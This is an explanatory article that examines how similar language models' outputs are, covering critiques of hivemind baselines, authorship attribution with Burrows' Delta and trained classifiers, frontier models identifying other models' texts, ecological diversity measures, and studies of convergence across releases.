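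They also object to the choice of example. In samples of 100 answers on each of 12 topics, the most common idea made up 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change. For nine of the other topics it made up 42% or less, and for nature only 23%. The best-known illustration of the hivemind is therefore close to the most extreme case in this set, and readers who generalize from it will overestimate how often models agree.

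### Eight models among fifty answers

The count of models in step 2 does not use a threshold. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, selected the 50 most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. If each model gave its own kind of answer, all 50 would come from one model. The average was about eight, which they interpreted as a sign that models are hard to tell apart.

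Schaeffer and colleagues supply the opposite extreme. If the model made no difference at all, the 50 answers would resemble a random draw from the pool. The chance that such a draw misses all 50 answers by a given model is about 0.125, so the expected number of models is

25 × (1 − 0.125) ≈ 21.9

Eight models is closer to one than to 22. But 22 is not quite the right expectation, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because the 50 answers were grouped for their similarity. A model that repeats itself almost word for word can supply many of them even if other models share its idea. The count therefore mixes repetition within models with similarity between them. It also counts related models separately, and six of the 25 were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. A proper baseline would be the count for 25 writers known to be different from one another, which nobody has measured.

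Identical answers also need a baseline. Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus both produced the motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", but such mottos are formulaic and one company made both models. Overlap between models from different companies is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case, including "with bold, eye-catching". But people asked to complete "as busy as a…" would often give the same answer too, so we can't tell whether models coincide unusually often without human answers to the same prompts.

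### The published text and the question of a remedy

Step 4 is the least well supported. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about the others, and rewording the prompt raised measured diversity in their own experiment. Jiang and colleagues also did not test any changes to training.

Jiang and colleagues' closest thing to a reply is a version of *Artificial Hivemind* that is worded more cautiously than the passages their critics quote. It describes the random pairs as a guide to the scale and "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence", which concedes the main point about step 1. It also presents training as one part of a broader remedy. The caption of the famous plot mentions two "visually prominent regions", although the main text still refers to two "primary visual clusters". This version does not cite the critique, so the changes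 may have had another cause. The measurements are the same in both versions.

### Four baselines and their questions

The right baseline depends on what a researcher wants to know. The cosines here all come from text-embedding-3-small:

| Compare the answers with | Typical cosine | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers to other prompts | 0.11 | Do the answers respond to the prompt? |
| Answers to the same prompt with different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Do the answers share ideas, beyond what the task imposes? |
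| The same model's other answers to the prompt | about 0.8–0.9 | Are two models as alike as one model is to itself? |
| People's answers to the same prompt | unknown | Are models more uniform than people? |

The third comparison is useful because models differ in how much they repeat themselves. Jiang and colleagues found that answers from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.88 to one another, 0.81 to DeepSeek-V3's and 0.75 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which suggests that GPT-4o is distinguishable from both. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.81 with itself and 0.79 with the much larger 405B version, so its answers were almost as similar to the larger model's as to one another. A between-model score of about 0.8 therefore means something different for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 than for the two Llama models. The comparison does not show whether the answers are varied, because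 two models that always use the river image are as hard to tell apart as two that use the same wide mix of images.

Random pairs of answers to different prompts are a poor baseline for comparing ideas, but they are useful for measuring style. With a measure that responds to style, a researcher could compare one model's answers across many prompts with people's answers to the same prompts. The original comparison was flawed because it used unrelated answers to judge whether related ones had converged.

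### The missing human answers

The public worry about homogeneity is that models will narrow the range of human expression. Only the fourth baseline directly addresses that worry, and neither side has it. Infinity-Chat includes 31,250 human annotations, but they are judgments of models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river is among the oldest metaphors for time, familiar since Heraclitus. The models' 80% or 90% could reflect a human habit, if most people would also write about a river, or a severe narrowing, if people would do so only a fifth of the time.

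Asking people how many answers a prompt allows does not show how similar their own answers would be. Someone can agree that hundreds of metaphors for time are possible and still write about a river. Jiang and colleagues asked annotators this question, and 35% of the judgments were that a prompt had more than 20 reasonable answers. The models' answers had an average similarity of 0.800 on prompts where at least one of three annotators gave that reply, and 0.837 on the other prompts.

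The comparison also depends on whether the human answers come from one person or many. One person who wrote 50 metaphors in a row would remember the earlier ones and try something new, whereas the model's 50 samples are generated independently. If the concern is homogeneity across society, 50 people writing one answer each are a better match, because in practice many users give the same request to one model. These people should follow the same instructions as the model and write answers of similar length, or the comparison will also reflect those differences.

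Such answers used to be easy to buy from crowdworkers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three prompts, suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and did not use them as a baseline. Software that detects machine text is only a partial solution. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a test of the detector Pangram on research abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. The first result is a check for false positives, since nobody could have used a chatbot then. Nobody knows which of the recent abstracts were machine-written, so Pangram could have flagged some human text and missed some machine text. The post also cites an audit that found almost no errors on medium and long texts, but a study that asks for a metaphor about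 time may get answers of a single sentence. Discarding every flagged answer could also bias the baseline. If people wrote any of them, the study would lose the human answers most like a model's, and the remaining ones would make human writing look more distinctive than it is.

Older texts are a safer human baseline, and Sourati and colleagues, for example, started from stories and abstracts that predate ChatGPT. But Infinity-Chat's prompts have no human answers from those years, so a researcher would have to choose prompts that already have many, and models may have seen those answers in training. Supervised writing without internet access would ensure that people wrote the answers themselves, but 50 people answering each of 100 prompts means collecting 5,000 answers. It would still not show how people wrote before chatbots, because the participants will have spent years reading machine text.

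## Authorship attribution as a measure of difference between models

Authorship attribution, the task of working out who wrote a text, can measure differences between models without using human answers as a baseline. If two models wrote in exactly the same way, a program could only guess which of them had produced a text, and it would be right half the time. Accuracy reliably above that level means that the models' outputs differ in some respect. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution in this way to measure how distinctive models are.

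### Burrows' Delta

The classic tool for attribution is a distance that John Burrows published in 2002. It compares how often writers use the most common words. Words such as "the", "and" and "but" suit the purpose because they occur in texts on every subject and writers seldom choose them deliberately. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the most common words in the whole collection, often 150 of them, and find how frequently each writer uses each one.
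2. For each word, compute the mean and standard deviation of its frequency across the collection.
3. Convert every frequency to a z-score by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.
4. For two writers, take the difference between their z-scores for each word, ignore the sign, and average over all the words.

With n words,

Delta = (|z-score of word 1 for A − z-score of word 1 for B| + … + the same for word n) ÷ n

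This invented example uses three words and a text that might be by either of two models. The frequencies are per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets:

| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Model A | Model B | Disputed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 70 (+1.0) | 55 (−0.5) | 65 (+0.5) |
| and | 30 | 5 | 30 (0.0) | 35 (+1.0) | 28 (−0.4) |
| but | 5 | 2 | 3 (−1.0) | 8 (+1.5) | 4 (−0.5) |

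The disputed text's distance is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.47 from Model A and (1.0 + 1.4 + 2.0) ÷ 3 = 1.47 from Model B, so Delta assigns it to Model A. The z-scores prevent "the" from dominating the result. The two models differ by 15 uses of "the" and only five of "but", yet the difference in "but" is larger relative to how much that word's frequency usually varies.

*Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Rudnicka applied Delta to texts about diabetes. A random tenth of ChatGPT's texts had a distance of 0.92 from all of ChatGPT's texts and 1.49 from Gemini's. For a random tenth of Gemini's texts, the distances were 0.84 from Gemini's and 1.45 from ChatGPT's. If each full set still included its own sample, the comparison is somewhat biased toward the correct model. One visible difference was that ChatGPT preferred the word "glucose" and Gemini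 preferred "sugar".

### Classifiers trained on model outputs

A trained classifier learns from the data which features to use. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 answers to the same prompts from each of five 2024 chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained an embedding model on 10,000 answers from each to predict which model wrote an answer, and tested it on the rest. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

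Related models were harder to separate. Accuracy was 59.8% for four sizes of Qwen2.5, against 25% by chance, and only 63.1% for distinguishing the 14-billion-parameter version from the 32-billion-parameter one. For four base models from different companies, accuracy was 87.3%, and for their instruction-tuned versions it was 96.3%. This suggests that post-training makes models more distinctive, but some of the gap may come from the tasks, since the base models continued web pages and the tuned ones answered requests.

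Like a style embedding, a classifier may rely on what the texts are about instead of how they are written, a problem known as topic leakage. Giving every model the same prompts removes the most obvious form of leakage. Leakage can still occur if a model's answers to the same prompt are split between the training and test sets, because the classifier may then match near-duplicates.

Dietrich (2026) tested for leakage in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* Models from several companies analysed 55 political statements five times each, and a small classifier learned to identify the source. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1, was 0.996 when training and test texts shared statements, 0.991 when they did not, and 0.978 on 24 entirely new statements. Leakage therefore explains very little of the accuracy. Sun and colleagues found the same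 when the material differed more. A classifier trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another was right at least 88% of the time for four instruction-tuned models.

### What survives rewriting

To find out which features gave the models away, Sun and colleagues altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four base models (chance 25%) |
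|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Words only, without punctuation or layout | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Layout marks only | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 44.7% |

Word choice alone is nearly enough to identify which chat model wrote an answer. Even the first token identified the model with about 50% accuracy, because each model has its own habitual openings. Layout alone also identifies chat models surprisingly well, but it hardly helps with base models, which mostly write plain text.

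The cues overlap, so the drop in accuracy after removing one does not measure its importance. Shuffling the words destroys sentence structure, and paraphrasing replaces many of the words, yet accuracy stays around 90% either way because the classifier can use the cues that remain.

Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that meaning does more than exact wording to identify a model, which goes further than the evidence supports. A Chinese translation removes English word choice, but it can keep the number of sections, the order of the points, the use of lists and the length of the answer, all of which are matters of style. The summaries are better evidence of a difference in content, because reducing each answer to one paragraph removes most of its layout. Accuracy on the summaries was 58.1%, far below the accuracy on the original answers but still almost three times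 chance. Some of that accuracy may reflect how much detail the original answers gave.

### Asking a frontier model

A language model can also attribute texts without any special training. Dietrich gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the names of four possible model families, one of them its own, and asked which had written each analysis. Claude was right 70% of the time, and 99.6% of the time with 40 labelled examples in the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance without examples and reached only about 39% with them. Dietrich suspects that recognizing its own writing gave Claude an advantage, but Claude correctly identified 97% of Gemini's texts and only 79% of its own.

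Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, made the task much harder by providing no list of candidates and no examples. They had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, from 25 prompts in each genre. Five frontier models then read the 2,542 texts one at a time and named the model they thought had written each:

| Detector | Right lab: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Right lab: texts from the other eight labs | Right model: all texts |
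|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The results in the first column are impressive and not limited to English. Opus 5.5 did equally well on opinion pieces in seven other languages. But the detectors name the three big labs too often. Fable was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% when it answered "OpenAI", because it also assigned many texts from other labs to these two. A correct "Anthropic" for a Claude text is therefore weaker evidence than the 99.8% figure makes it seem. The texts were also long, typically about 900 words for news and 2,000 for stories, so the results provide little evidence about one-sentence answers.

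The detectors had to explain their answers, and the three best largely agreed about each lab's habits. They associated GPT with hedged claims, aphorisms and a missing comma before the last item in a list; Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes; and Gemini with stacked adjectives and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. Some of the cues concerned content rather than style. Gemini's news articles included invented named sources, and GPT's texts mentioned gaps in the evidence. Attribution accuracy therefore measures differences in both style and content, and measuring the contribution of either requires texts with the other removed. The explanations are also not fully reliable, since a detector may list features that did not determine its answer.

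### Unfamiliar models, distillation and shared style

Wrong attributions are also informative. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and by GLM-5.3, from its competitor Zhipu.

The detectors may have been unfamiliar with these models. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, but Fable's main training data ends in June. A detector that cannot identify a text's source may guess a well-known lab, as Opus 5.5 and Argon did with the older Kimi K2. They attributed about 90% of its texts to Claude, but their explanations mentioned few of the traits that distinguish Claude from other models.

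Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation, though. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 95% of the texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and 99% of those by Gemini 4 Argon, although both models were released after it. A new model is evidently easy to attribute to the right lab if it writes like its predecessors. Fable named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6, the two releases before K3, but for none of those by K3. Moonshot's style seems to have changed between K2.6 and K3.

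Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, could cause such a change. In a controlled experiment, Sun and colleagues found that the source of the training text determined a model's style much more than the underlying model did. When they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also fine-tuned two copies of the base model Qwen2.5 7B, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

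The evidence for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 is circumstantial. Desai and colleagues cite a US government advisory stating that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and an Anthropic report that Zhipu ran a 17-day campaign to collect Claude's outputs shortly before releasing GLM-5.3. Anthropic also reported that Alibaba had distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 to 3.7, yet Fable correctly named Alibaba for 89% of the texts by Qwen3.6 27B. Perhaps that model was not distilled from Claude, or distillation gave it skills without affecting its prose.

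Desai and colleagues checked the detectors against Burrows' Delta, which doesn't use information about which lab made a model. They used the 150 most common words plus 16 features of punctuation, sentence length and formatting. To get a baseline, they split each model's texts at random into halves, which were about 0.2 apart. Every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own lab in all three genres. These distances are not comparable with Delta values from studies that use different texts and features. In Rudnicka's study, for example, texts by the same model were 0.84 to 0.92 apart.

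The check largely supports the detectors. The closer another lab's model was to Claude relative to GPT, as measured by Delta, the more of its texts the detectors attributed to Claude, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The newest Kimi, GLM and MiniMax models and Qwen3.8 Max had Delta distances of 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model, compared with at least 0.27 for earlier releases. The newer models' distances are only slightly larger than the distance between separate samples of text from the same model.

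A general trend could produce the same pattern, since recent models from several labs pack more information into each sentence. Desai and colleagues controlled for six measures of this density and recalculated the distances. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model, but their shifts towards Claude shrank to 48% and 71% of their original size, respectively. The shifts of the Qwen and MiniMax models towards GPT hardly changed. About half of Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude may therefore come from the general trend.

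A simpler form of the method is less reliable. Sun and colleagues left one model out of the classifier's training set and recorded which of the other models it attributed that model's texts to. It attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's answers to ChatGPT, but also most of Claude's and Gemini's. The classifier had to pick one of the candidates even if none was a close match, so the Grok-2 result alone does not show that Grok learned from ChatGPT. Elon Musk has, however, testified that the company behind Grok "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

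### The case for model idiolects

An idiolect is one person's habitual way of using a language. Rudnicka and Juzek argue that each model has something similar, and that researchers who describe "AI language" in general have often described only ChatGPT. They compared six models from an existing 2024 collection with six they ran in 2026, using the same prompts about climate, global warming, mathematics anxiety and health misinformation.

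Models of the same period can differ greatly in how often they use contractions such as "don't" and "it's". In texts about health misinformation, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 30,612 contractions per million words and GPT-5.4 Mini used 1,236, a 25-fold difference. GPT-3.5 used 120. A reader would probably notice the difference between Haiku and the other two.

Rudnicka and Juzek also plotted the models by their use of the 150 most common words. Two new runs of Mistral 7B fell at almost the same point, fairly close to the original 2024 texts, which indicates that a model's profile is reproducible. The main axis of the plot separated the 2024 collection from the 2026 one. The newer texts had more direct argument, and the older ones had more abstract nouns. The one exception was Mistral Nemo, which was run in 2026 but fell with the 2024 texts, consistent with the model itself dating from 2024.

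The plot gives less support to the claim that each model is consistent. Each point represents 10,000 words, or roughly eight to 33 answers, depending on the model. This averaging hides differences between answers. The plot also covers only health misinformation, although an idiolect should persist across topics. The classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested on unfamiliar collections of prompts are better evidence of that persistence.

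### Why similar models can be easy to tell apart

How accurately a classifier can identify which model wrote an answer depends on how much the models differ relative to the variation within each model. Models can therefore be similar to one another even if a classifier can identify each from a single answer, as long as each model's own answers vary little.

Suppose that two models differ in one feature, the average number of commas per sentence, and that the values for each model's answers follow a normal distribution. Let d be the gap between the two models' means and s the standard deviation within each model. If both models wrote equally many texts, the best rule is to draw the line halfway between the means. A text ends up on the wrong side only if it lies more than d/2 from its own model's mean, in the direction of the other model. Therefore

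best possible accuracy = Φ(d/2s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. Now suppose that a later version of each model writes more uniformly:

| | Earlier versions | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean commas per sentence | 2.0 and 3.0 | 2.25 and 2.75 |
| Gap between the models (d) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Spread within each model (s) | 1 | 0.25 |
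| Best possible accuracy | 69% | 84% |
| Variance of all answers together | 1.25 | 0.125 |

The models' answers have become more similar, and the variance of their combined answers has fallen by 90%. But the models are now easier to tell apart, because the variation within each model's answers shrank faster than the difference between models.

Small differences also add up. If a classifier combines k independent features, each with the same gap d and spread s, the total gap grows in proportion to k but the spread only in proportion to its square root, so the accuracy is Φ(√k × d/2s). When d equals s, accuracy is 69% with one feature, 84% with four and 98% with 16. Real features are partly correlated, so a classifier needs more of them to reach the same accuracy, but it can use hundreds of common words.

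Some evidence suggests that real models resemble the later versions in this example. Rudnicka and Juzek compared their models with Reddit opinion posts and Reuters news. People varied more than models did, both within one writer's texts and between writers. Homogeneous but identifiable models would produce this pattern. However, the human writers had not answered the same prompts, so their wider range of subjects could explain part of the difference. Sun and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt shared more words when they came from one model (a score of 0.66 out of 1) than when they came from two (0.50). This shows a difference between models, but there is no human figure to compare it with.

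The two findings can also concern different features. If every model compared time to a river, but one used curly apostrophes and another straight ones, their content would be identical and a classifier could still tell those two apart every time.

### What accuracy leaves out

The apostrophes also show why attribution accuracy does not measure how large a difference would seem to a reader. One reliable mannerism is enough to identify a model. In Dietrich's research, GPT-5.2 could be identified by the phrase "not verifiable as stated", which it repeated in its analyses, but someone who read only one analysis might not notice anything odd.

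Accuracy also doesn't measure variety within a model. A classifier can perfectly distinguish two models that each repeat a different fixed answer, or two models whose answers vary widely but never overlap. Sun and colleagues used a classifier to identify which of five temperature settings between 0 and 1 had produced a given answer from Llama 3.1 8B. It was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Temperature strongly affects how much repeated answers differ but is hard to infer from a single answer, so researchers have to compare several answers to the same prompt to see its effect.

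Low accuracy may simply mean that the classifier is weak. On the same texts by four base models, an older embedding model, BERT, reached 66.0% and the newest one reached 87.3%. On the same texts from the three big labs, GPT-6.1 Sol identified the right lab for 59% and Fable 5.2 for almost 100%. An accuracy figure is therefore a minimum estimate of how distinguishable models are. A fall from one year to the next is evidence of convergence only if the researchers used the same method, prompts, text lengths and number of candidates both times. Even then, the models could have moved closer together or each could have become more varied. When Llama and Gemma were trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. By the formula above, this means that the ratio of the gap to the spread fell from about 3.6 to 0.5. Accuracy gives only this ratio, so measuring the gap and the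 spread separately requires a distance such as Delta, calculated both between models and among each model's own answers.

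## Similarity between models, now and across releases

Schaeffer and colleagues borrow a method from ecology to separate repetition within models from resemblance between them. They describe two forests with the same 50 species of tree. In one, every small plot contains all 50. In the other, each plot contains only one species, which changes from plot to plot. A count for the whole forest gives 50 in both cases, even though the variety within each plot is very different.

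### Alpha, beta and gamma diversity

Ecologists call the variety within a plot alpha diversity, the difference between plots beta diversity, and the variety of the whole forest gamma diversity. For language models, each model is a plot and its answers to a prompt are the trees. With D for any measure of diversity,

alpha = average over all models of D(one model's answers)

beta = D(the models' mean answers)

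gamma = D(all answers by all models)

A model's mean answer is the average of its embeddings. With Rao's Q, alpha and beta add up to gamma, so the split given earlier for the metaphors is 0.191 + 0.150 = 0.341. Other measures do not add up this way. The effective rank of the same metaphors was 17.4 for alpha, 6.5 for beta and 43.7 for gamma. Gamma is larger than the sum of the other two because pooling the models adds directions of variation that no single model covers.

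Alpha and beta can each be high or low, which gives four situations:

| | Low beta | High beta |
|---|---|---|
| Low alpha | Every model repeats itself, and all give similar answers | Every model repeats itself, but each has its own answer |
| High alpha | Every model varies, and all cover the same range | Every model varies, and each covers a different range |

The hivemind argument holds only if both alpha and beta are low. If alpha is low and beta is high, a user who wants ten different ideas can ask ten models, but if both are low, asking more models hardly helps.

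Beta can include differences in format as well as ideas. Of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, time had the largest share of its variation between models (0.157 out of 0.301, or 52%), even though 80% of the answers about time used the same image. Layout may partly explain this, since three Gemini models listed several metaphors in more than 80% of their answers and the five OpenAI models never did.

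An older comparison by Zamaraeva and colleagues found almost no beta diversity in grammar, meaning that combining the models added almost no variety. The pooled news paragraphs from their six base models had a Shannon index of 3.265 for syntactic constructions, equivalent to about 26 equally common constructions. Each model alone already had the equivalent of 25 to 27.

### The normalized score N

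Alpha and beta come in the units of whatever measure produced them, so a beta for embeddings cannot be compared with a beta for answer length. Qiu and colleagues wanted to compare 25 measures, and therefore put them on a common scale. They first turned each measure into a distance between two answers. For a number such as length, the distance is the absolute difference. For a yes-or-no feature such as a header, it is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't. For a set of proportions, such as the shares of each word class, it is a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. They then averaged the distance over three kinds of pairs:

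- D_intra: two answers by the same model to the same prompt
- D_inter: two answers by different models to the same prompt
- D_random: two answers drawn at random from all prompts and models

The normalized score is

N = (D_random − D_inter) ÷ (D_random − D_intra)

N is 1 if two models are as similar to each other as each is to itself, and 0 if they are as different as random answers to random questions. For embeddings,

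N = (0.895 − 0.176) ÷ (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 ÷ 0.794, or about 0.905

For opening formulas such as "Sure!" or "That's a great question",

N = (0.357 − 0.324) ÷ (0.357 − 0.068) = 0.033 ÷ 0.289, or about 0.115

The distance for openings is the share of answer pairs in which only one answer begins with a formula. It was 6.8% for pairs from the same model and 32.4% for pairs from different models.

### What 18 models share

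Qiu and colleagues took 300 questions from Infinity-Chat and removed any instructions about style or format, so the results reflect the models' default behavior. They tested 18 models: three releases from each of five open families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), plus DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. They used a language model to filter out refusals, unfinished answers and leaked reasoning, which left 279 prompts with at least 30 usable answers from every model.

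This selection from the 25 measures adds a column that Qiu and colleagues do not report, the between-model distance divided by the within-model distance:

| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pair | N | Between ÷ within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 | 1.7 |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 | 1.2 |
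| Mix of emotions | 0.062 | 0.115 | 0.325 | 0.797 | 1.9 |
| Mix of word classes | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.715 | 2.1 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 | 2.2 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 | 3.1 |
| Wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 | 1.1 |
| Vocabulary richness (MTLD) | 21.6 | 38.2 | 46.5 | 0.332 | 1.8 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 | 5.1 |
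| Opening formula | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 | 4.8 |
| Closing formula | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 | 3.0 |

Judged by N, the models resemble one another in meaning, emotional tone and broad grammar, but differ in wording, vocabulary richness, headers, openings and endings. The contrast between meaning and wording held for all six types of question in Qiu and colleagues' sample.

The random pairs strongly affect that ranking. The between-model distance is 1.8 times the within-model distance for vocabulary richness and 1.7 times for embeddings, so the models are about equally distinct on both. Yet N is 0.332 for vocabulary richness and 0.905 for embeddings, because a change of subject makes embeddings far more distant but hardly alters vocabulary richness. With a reference distance of 0.3 instead of 0.895, N for embeddings would drop to 0.62. Schaeffer and colleagues raised this objection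 to the random pairs in *Artificial Hivemind*. N avoids it only in part, because it compares models with themselves on the same prompts but still uses unrelated answers to set the scale.

N also cannot show how much models differ in habits that do not depend on the prompt. If a model is equally likely to open with "Sure!" whatever the question, random pairs disagree about as often as pairs of answers to the same question. D_random is then almost equal to D_inter, so N is near zero whether the models differ a lot or only slightly (−1/17 in either case with 18 models). Qiu and colleagues recognize that random pairs are not a strict upper limit for such measures, and advise reading N as a ranking alongside the raw distances.

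The raw distances confirm most of the differences in form. Between-model distances for headers and openings are about five times the within-model distances, and those for length and closings are about three times. The ratio for wording is small only because BLEU distances are all close to their maximum of 1. The difference is clearer in BLEU overlap, which is 0.163 for two answers by the same model and 0.061 for two by different models. The evidence that vocabulary richness distinguishes models more than meaning does is much weaker, because it depends entirely on the random pairs.

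The embedding distances can also be converted into alpha and beta, because for embeddings of length 1

distance between two models = average distance within them + half the squared distance between their mean embeddings

The second part is 0.176 − 0.101 = 0.075 on average. For 18 models, that gives an alpha of 0.101 and a beta of 0.071, so about 41% of the variation is between models. The share was 44% for the metaphors in Schaeffer and colleagues' study. An N of 0.905 therefore does not mean that the models are nearly interchangeable, even in the aspect where they score as most alike.

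*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman, 2026) provides separate evidence that embeddings miss differences between models. Tieman measured how well the outputs of 38 models compressed in pairs, rather than embedding them. The resulting distances revealed groupings of models that semantic similarity did not. They also helped predict which pairs of models would fail on the same benchmark questions, even after accounting for semantic similarity and the models' ability.

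### Falling distances between providers

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend over time in the similarity of 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. (This is not the Patel who developed StyleDistance.) Each model answered two sets of prompts, with one answer per prompt. The first set was the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for original and unexpected uses of a common object such as a shoe, here with ten objects. The second was the 100 Infinity-Chat questions that Jiang and colleagues used. They embedded the answers with MiniLM.

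Patel and colleagues grouped the release months into nine successive periods and compared only models from different providers within the same period. They fitted a straight line to the distances. To keep providers with many models from dominating, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per family in each period.

| Prompts | Distance in the first period | Distance in the last period | Slope per period |
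|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | about 0.50 | below 0.40 | −0.01385 |
| Infinity-Chat | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 | −0.00167 |

The slope was negative in all 1,000 repetitions for both sets, so the direction did not depend on which model represented each family. The fall was more than 20% on the Alternate Uses Task but only about 5% on Infinity-Chat, where most of it came from 2025 onward.

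The larger fall is hard to interpret because Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text. Two long lists tend to share more uses than two short ones, so the distance could fall because newer models write longer lists. It would also fall if models had settled on the same layout. Patel and colleagues include answer length and layout in their suggestions for future work. MiniLM may also have cut off the longer answers, since by default it processes only about the first 256 tokens.

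### Rising distances on most other measures

Qiu and colleagues examined change over time with the 15 open models, one release per family for each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Within-model distance changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of them, so the newer models repeat themselves more. This agrees with the narrower grammar that Gude and colleagues found in newer models' news writing. Between-model distance changed significantly on 21 measures, but it rose on 14 of those:

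| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Paragraphs per 100 words | −22.3% |
| Embedding of the whole answer | −10.0% |
| Wording (BLEU) | +1.2% |
| Wording (ROUGE-L) | +3.2% |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | +9.6% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Average word frequency | +32.5% |
| Vocabulary richness (MTLD) | +78.0% |
| Opening formula | +85.1% |
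| Closing formula | +169.0% |

The count of 14 out of 21 is less informative than the individual rows. It gives the tiny change in BLEU as much weight as the change in closing formulas, and some measures overlap, such as the use of lists and the number of list items. Different measures could easily have given a different majority.

The increase in sentence-by-sentence distance is the most surprising, because it suggests that the models' content diverged even as their embeddings converged. This measure matches every sentence in one answer with the closest sentence in the other, then does the same in reverse, so it can detect differences that an embedding of the whole answer blurs. For instance, the earlier pair of answers with a similarity of 0.852 both explain what a linear graph is, but one gives a definition that describes a closed loop. Length may explain some of the increase, however.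 The gap in length between models grew by almost a third, and when one answer is much longer than another, more of its sentences have no close match. Length may also explain some of the change in BLEU and ROUGE-L.

### How far both can be true

Both studies found that embedding distances between models fell on Infinity-Chat questions, by about 5% in one and 10% in the other, even though they used different models, periods and embedding programs. Patel and colleagues suggest the fall means that models are becoming less creative, while Qiu and colleagues argue that embeddings increasingly overstate how alike models are.

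All of these trends could occur together. Suppose that in 2024 two models each answer in one plain sentence, comparing time sometimes to a river and sometimes to a thief. In 2026 both always choose the river, but one begins with "Great question!" and ends with an offer of help, and the other does neither. The two models' ideas have become more alike and their openings and endings less alike, while each model's answers vary less from one to the next.

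The distance between two models includes the average distance within them, as the equation for embeddings shows. If each model's answers became more uniform, the distance between models would fall even if their mean answers stayed the same. Patel and colleagues cannot rule this out because they collected only one answer per prompt from each model. Part of the trend they found could be a fall in alpha rather than beta.

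A rise in between-model distance is stronger evidence, because greater repetition alone would lower that distance. The average word frequency in two answers by the same model differed by 0.097 in 2024 and 0.080 in 2026, while the difference for answers by different models rose from 0.138 to 0.183. The between-model difference therefore exceeded the same-model difference by 0.041 in 2024 and 0.103 in 2026, so the models' vocabularies moved apart on this measure. The models also became easier to distinguish by it, as in the earlier example of models whose spread shrinks faster than the gap between them.

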